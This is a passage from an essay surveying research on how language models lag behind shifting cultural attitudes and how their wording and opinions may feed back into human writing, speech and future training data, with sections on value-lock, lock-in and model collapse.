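| All text, with volume doubling every three years | 4.3 years | 9 points |
| The same, with the latest year raised to half the total | 2.9 years | 6 points |
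| The latest year only | 0.5 years | 1 point |

The last option gives the smallest lag, but it would cause the forgetting that replaying old text prevents. Real lags could be larger because new web crawls contain many old pages.

A model that has learned when passages were written can avoid the error by giving recent ones more weight when someone asks about the present, or by extending the trend. Current models seem to do this only in part, since their descriptions of countries still trail the latest surveys by several years on average.

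A reversal in opinion can hide the problem. Suppose support rose by two points a year until three years ago and has fallen by two points a year since. Half of the text then comes from the decline and overstates current support, while the older half understates it by the same amount on average. The model would match the latest survey exactly even though it had not learned that opinion had turned.

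Recent text also over-represents people who write a lot. When asked to invent characters, Talkie mostly produces physicians, journalists, gentlemen and compositors, many of them in London, according to Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* Such people were the ones who tended to publish in the 19th century. Far more people write today, but much of their writing is in private messages, and some people hardly write at all. Fear in the British tweets rose again around 1 June 2020, when the government eased the lockdown, but fear in the survey did not. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that worried people may have been tweeting more. Adding another month of tweets wouldn't correct for this imbalance.

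Further training doesn't fully remove what a model learned earlier. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on text from one period stayed within that period better than an existing model fine-tuned on text from the same period.

### Values from post-training

The text-age calculation applies to a base model. Post-training adds values from a different source, which can be older or newer than the pretraining text.

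Developers of historical models have this problem in reverse. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. To turn it into an assistant, they needed example questions and answers. If living people or a modern chatbot had written these, they would have brought in present-day language and assumptions. Luo and colleagues did not think it was enough to remove modern facts or tell a chatbot to imitate old prose, so they accepted an answer only if its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "thou".

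The effect of modern post-training on a historical model is less certain. Talkie's developers used feedback from a modern AI system, and Luo and colleagues argue that this is bound to introduce modern habits. In the *Chronologic* tests, however, the post-trained Talkie wrote in a style about 13 years too modern, compared with 30 years for its base model. Post-training seems to have made it better at following the requested date. The tests measured style, so post-training could still have shifted Talkie's moral views.

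In commercial assistants, post-training deliberately changes which attitudes a model expresses. Kozlowski and colleagues chose the original GPT-3 partly because it had not been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers models towards sounding like a helpful professional and away from offensive or controversial statements. Preference training also moved the nine open models described earlier away from Nigerian opinion and towards American opinion. A developer could therefore remove the nine-point lag from pretraining and then reintroduce it by training on ratings collected four years ago. New ratings could also update an assistant's manners without new pretraining, but they would reflect the raters' views rather than the population's.

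*Inflation attitudes of large language models*, published by the Bank of England, reports that models with later release dates gave higher perceptions of inflation. Newer training text from years of rising prices could explain this, but so could changes in post-training between releases, and the two are hard to separate from outside.

### Four positions on the open question

Daryani and colleagues draw on cultural psychology, which treats culture as a process that people pass on and revise. Shen and colleagues add that training on cultural data often assumes developers can specify a culture fully in advance. One could go further, though neither group does, and argue that a frozen model can describe a cultural practice but never take part in it. When friends turn a phrase into a joke, each use changes how they will take the next one, but a frozen model's weights stay the same.

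However, the model's context does change with every message, so it can pick up the joke during the conversation. People also join new practices with habits they formed decades ago. The stronger argument would fail if, year after year, community members who read messages without knowing who wrote them found a frozen model as fluent as their friends.

Others hope that retraining can keep models current. Saha and colleagues suggest training models on sources from known periods and teaching them to predict how survey answers change. The weekly Twitter adapters show that updates can take little compute and follow a sudden change in mood. A simple argument for retraining is that new weights affect every answer, not only those that trigger a search, but neither study claims that retraining is enough.

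Supporters of retraining can answer the objections above: developers could give recent text more weight, seek out missing groups and collect new ratings with each update. If a developer did all of this every month and the model still trailed new surveys whenever opinion shifted, retraining would not be enough. Retraining would also be hard to justify if last year's model wrote just as naturally as this year's when given the same search results.

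A third possibility is that a capable frozen model can infer the present from current text in its context. Underwood and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar about the past: the first convincing historical chatbots may be models that check their own output for anachronisms, rather than models kept ignorant of later events. In their study, reasoning models chose the authentic passage over their own weak answers 71–84% of the time. By the same logic, a model given a few hundred recent messages might detect where its habits differ from the writers' and adjust.

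The story ratings count against this, although the models were small and the search results contained descriptions rather than messages. Someone also has to find the right messages, and many are private. A direct test would give the same recent messages to models of similar ability whose cutoffs are a year apart, then have them write to the same people. If older models did progressively worse on conventions that had changed since their cutoffs, the recent messages would not be making up for the age of the weights.

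The last position is that a model shouldn't follow every shift in attitudes. The closest statement of it comes from work on old prejudices. *Wieszcz-XIX* recommends against offering its models to the public without a filter and a clear explanation of what they are, but keeps them unfiltered for historians. The same reasoning could apply to new prejudices. Few people would want an assistant to adopt the hostility towards Chinese people in the pandemic tweets, however common it was.

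It is hard to decide who should choose which cultural shifts a model follows. If a developer declines to follow a shift, the model keeps the values of an earlier date or of the developer's own raters, and users who have changed their minds may find it out of touch or offensive. Separating description from endorsement is a partial answer, because the model can then report that hostility has grown without expressing it. Evidence can't settle which attitudes deserve to spread, but a finding that models trained not to express an attitude also became worse at predicting who holds it and why would show that this separation doesn't work.

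## How models may slow or steer the culture they learn from

A model that lags behind a culture may slow its change, because hundreds of millions of people now read what chatbots write. It could also change the culture's direction by spreading words and ideas that people would not have chosen themselves.

### Value-lock

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known case that language models may slow cultural change. It argues that social movements change a society partly by changing its language, but a model trained on earlier text repeats the older language, and wide use of the model reinforces it. The paper calls this risk "value-lock".

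"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the Black Lives Matter movement as an example of how a social movement can change the written record. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's volunteers covered shootings of Black people more fully and wrote the articles sooner. They also created and updated articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before these changes would have learned from a less complete record.

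This supports the first step of the argument, at least for movements that people write about. Bender and colleagues warn that news media often ignore peaceful protest, so a model may miss some movements even if its training text is recent.

The evidence for the second step, that models repeat older views, is mixed. The attitude tests found that models' descriptions of countries trail the latest surveys. Bender and colleagues thought even large companies probably couldn't afford to retrain often enough to keep up, but developers now release models with cutoffs only a few months old. The lag remains, so the cost of retraining can't be its only cause.

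For the third step, *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites experiments in which AI writing help steered users towards opinions the model's output favoured and moved culturally distinct writing towards styles the model represented more strongly. These experiments show that models influence people, but not that the influence pulls them back to older views. Post-training can lead a model to adopt new wording before many of its users do, and wide use would then speed up the change.

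### How a chatbot's words could return to it

For a model's habits to reinforce themselves over many years, they have to get back into the training text. The loop would work like this:

1. Training gives a model habits that differ from most people's, such as writing "delve" where they would write "explore".
2. People publish text that the model has drafted or edited, so "delve" appears more often.
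3. Readers pick up the word and use it without help.
4. A developer collects the new text and trains the next model on it.

The second step is easiest to measure in science, where papers have dates and archives keep them. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.19 million papers from 2017 to 2025. They used a list of 379 "marker" words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release. If β is the share of papers written with AI help, the share that contain a given word is:

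q = (1 − β) × p_human + β × p_AI

The researchers could count q, and they estimated p_human by extending the word's 2018–2022 trend. They didn't know p_AI, but it can't be more than 1, which gives a minimum for β:

β ≥ (q − p_human) / (1 − p_human)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. AI must therefore have helped with at least 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%, of the abstracts. Combining many marker words raised the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers.

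The 89% includes papers in which AI edited only a few sentences. In random passages of 255 words, the figure was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The method also assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed its earlier trend, so it would count a researcher who had started to write like a chatbot as an AI user.

Estimates depend heavily on the method. *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) found AI help in at least 10% of 2024 abstracts, while the newer method gives 31% for the same year.

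Scientists are not typical writers, and neither figure measures AI's share of new web text, which is harder to estimate because many pages have no reliable date and AI detectors make mistakes. News articles show a smaller effect. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared articles from 2020–2021 with articles from 2023–2024. Words that AI overuses became 15.1% more common on average, while similar words became 4.5% less common. But the words that AI overuses became less common in eight of the languages.

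### From writing into speech

Spontaneous speech is a better test of the third step, because nobody can paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes with unscripted conversation. It compared each word with a blend of other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

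In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison level by 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, but the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

A smaller study, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek's *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), found similar evidence in 22 million words from science and technology podcasts. A set of 20 AI-associated words became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms barely changed. Individual words varied a lot, and "crucial" and "realm" clearly declined.

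Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two names chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute break, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed the pattern. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change people's word choice within minutes, but it does not show how long the change lasts.

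By early 2026, the use of "delve" had since fallen to 15% below the comparison in science and technology podcasts, and to 35% below it in a sample of podcasts on all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI. Later OpenAI models also used it less, so models and speakers did not keep reinforcing each other's use of it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common. People may find it harder to notice and reject an assumption about family life, for example, than a conspicuous verb.

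### Whether AI help makes people's work more alike

New usages start with a few people, so a culture with less variety has less to draw on when it changes. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4. It also describes an experiment in which stories written with AI help were rated more creative but were more like one another. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI kept the main content but made the writing more uniform.

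*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combined six results and found that AI help lowered the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but six results are too few to estimate it precisely.

AI's effect on the variety of people's writing depends heavily on what they use it for. In Dong and Yakura (2026), *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and others thought of their own metaphor and had AI help explain it. The table shows how closely each metaphor resembled the rest of its group, with higher numbers meaning less variety.

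| Writers | No AI | AI supplies ideas | AI refines people's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Without AI, non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. When AI supplied the ideas, both groups' metaphors became more alike and the difference between the groups was no longer detectable. When AI refined the writers' own ideas, the ideas stayed varied, but the texts became more alike when the researchers included the written explanations in the comparison. Raters preferred the metaphors written with AI's ideas, so each writer has a reason to choose the method that reduces variety for everyone.

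Rewarding originality can partly offset AI's tendency to make people's writing more alike. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, had 200 people write stories and 400 write product pitches. Some could earn a bonus for originality and others for technical quality. Among those using AI, the originality bonus led to more varied writing, although the effect was statistically clear only for the pitches. Even with that bonus, their writing was less varied than that of people working without AI.

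One large experiment found the opposite effect. Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, asked more than 800 people for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tyre. Participants first saw examples from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, and their own ideas became examples for later ones. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas, but not more creative ones. Participants had no AI draft to accept, and the AI examples may have introduced new ideas to groups that would otherwise have recycled their own.

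Developers and users can also make AI's suggestions more varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models produced more diverse product ideas than older ones, but still fewer distinct ideas than people. Combining several companies' models or varying the prompts nearly closed the gap. The loss of variety therefore comes partly from many people using the same model in the same way.

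### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and models could become so reliant on each other's opinions that a false belief becomes permanent. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant and stays that way while the alternatives fade.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes measurements with random errors and tells the AI their current belief. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat this report as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count the same evidence twice, pass their increased confidence back to the AI, and count that evidence again in the next round.

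Let N − 1 be the number of people, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person, and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. Trust of 1 means accepting the other's belief with all the confidence it claims. The group becomes sure of a wrong answer if:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. Below it, people's own measurements and their shared beliefs both converge on the truth. The model leaves out fact-checking and conversations between people, and Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to fall as groups grow.

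They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. The copies started with opinions from Reddit on topics such as population decline, then repeatedly consulted another copy that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. Since every copy was the same model, some of this agreement may reflect that model's biases.

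The real-world data come from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 people over a year. The researchers measured the variety of concepts in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically clear.

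Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know why variety dropped. A new version has different abilities as well as newer training data, so people may have started using it for different tasks. The data also don't show that the new versions had learned from opinions that earlier versions influenced, which the loop requires.

The hypothesis also complicates the case for frequent retraining. Bender and colleagues feared that models would learn too rarely from a changing society. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the danger arises when the AI learns from people it has already influenced. If its weights are frozen and it learns nothing from users, λ₁ is zero and the feedback loop stops. Frequent updates could therefore help a model follow a culture while also strengthening its influence on that culture.

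### Model collapse

Variety can also disappear when models train on one another's output, even if people don't imitate the models. Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse" in 2023 and made it widely known with a 2024 article in *Nature*. They trained each new model on text from the previous one and found that rare cases disappeared first.

Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's messages contains a certain dialect word, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of those messages. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and in that case the next model can't learn it or pass it on. After five rounds, the chance that the word has disappeared is about 73%. A word that appeared in 100 of the 1,000 messages would almost certainly survive. New expressions are rare at first, so they would be among the most likely to disappear.

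In this example each round of training replaces all the earlier text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that the outcome is different when developers keep the original human text and add each model's output to it. In simple statistical models, replacing the data makes the error grow with every round. With accumulation, the error compared with that of the first model stays below a fixed limit:

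1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to a wider range of statistical models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) identifies some models that collapse even when data accumulate.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict these findings, reporting that collapse generally persists unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. That paper compares mixed data with the same amount of real data, whereas the accumulation results concern whether errors keep growing. Training on a mixture can give worse results than training on human text alone without errors growing indefinitely. *Position* (2025) points out that errors can stay limited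 even as the share of real data gradually approaches zero.

These theories treat human text as coming from a fixed source, but culture changes. Text from before ChatGPT is a safe source of human variety, but it gets older every year, so relying on it could preserve rare words but leave a model out of date. But Yakura and colleagues argue that recent text is no longer independent of AI, because people have begun to adopt chatbots' words.

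### Print, libraries and language models

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with writing, print and library catalogues, which also let people use what others have learned. Co-author Shalizi, writing as CRS (2025), defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass between minds.

Advances in printing helped new ideas spread in the 18th century and played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, even though the text of a printed book doesn't change. Readers used old material to argue for something new. People in a social movement could similarly use a frozen model to find forgotten precedents, translate leaflets or answer opponents, even if the model's wording was out of date.

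Farrell and colleagues point out that models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones, which could make culture more uniform. They don't assume that this will happen, and they suggest that developers could build groups of models with different perspectives that debate one another. Editors, peer review and libel laws limited some of the harm from print, but people had to work for a long time to establish them.

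The comparison with print also has limits. A book usually gives its author and date, so a reader can allow for its age, but a chatbot's answer combines text by many people from many years, usually without indicating which parts are old. Yakura and colleagues add that a very large number of people use a few companies' models, which makes the models more like early broadcasting than the internet.

Value-lock and the more hopeful view imply different speeds of cultural change. If models slow change, an older name for a group of people should survive longer among heavy chatbot users than among similar people who rarely use one. If models help change along, as print did, the newer name should spread at least as fast among heavy users as among the others. Researchers would have to measure this in unassisted speech, since a chatbot may have chosen the words in written text.

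A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters chatbots' replies. It could show some people the older name and others the newer one for several months. If both groups adopted whichever name they saw, models could steer a culture in either direction, and much would depend on developers' choices. If people rejected the older name but picked up the newer one, value-lock would be weaker than Bender and colleagues feared.
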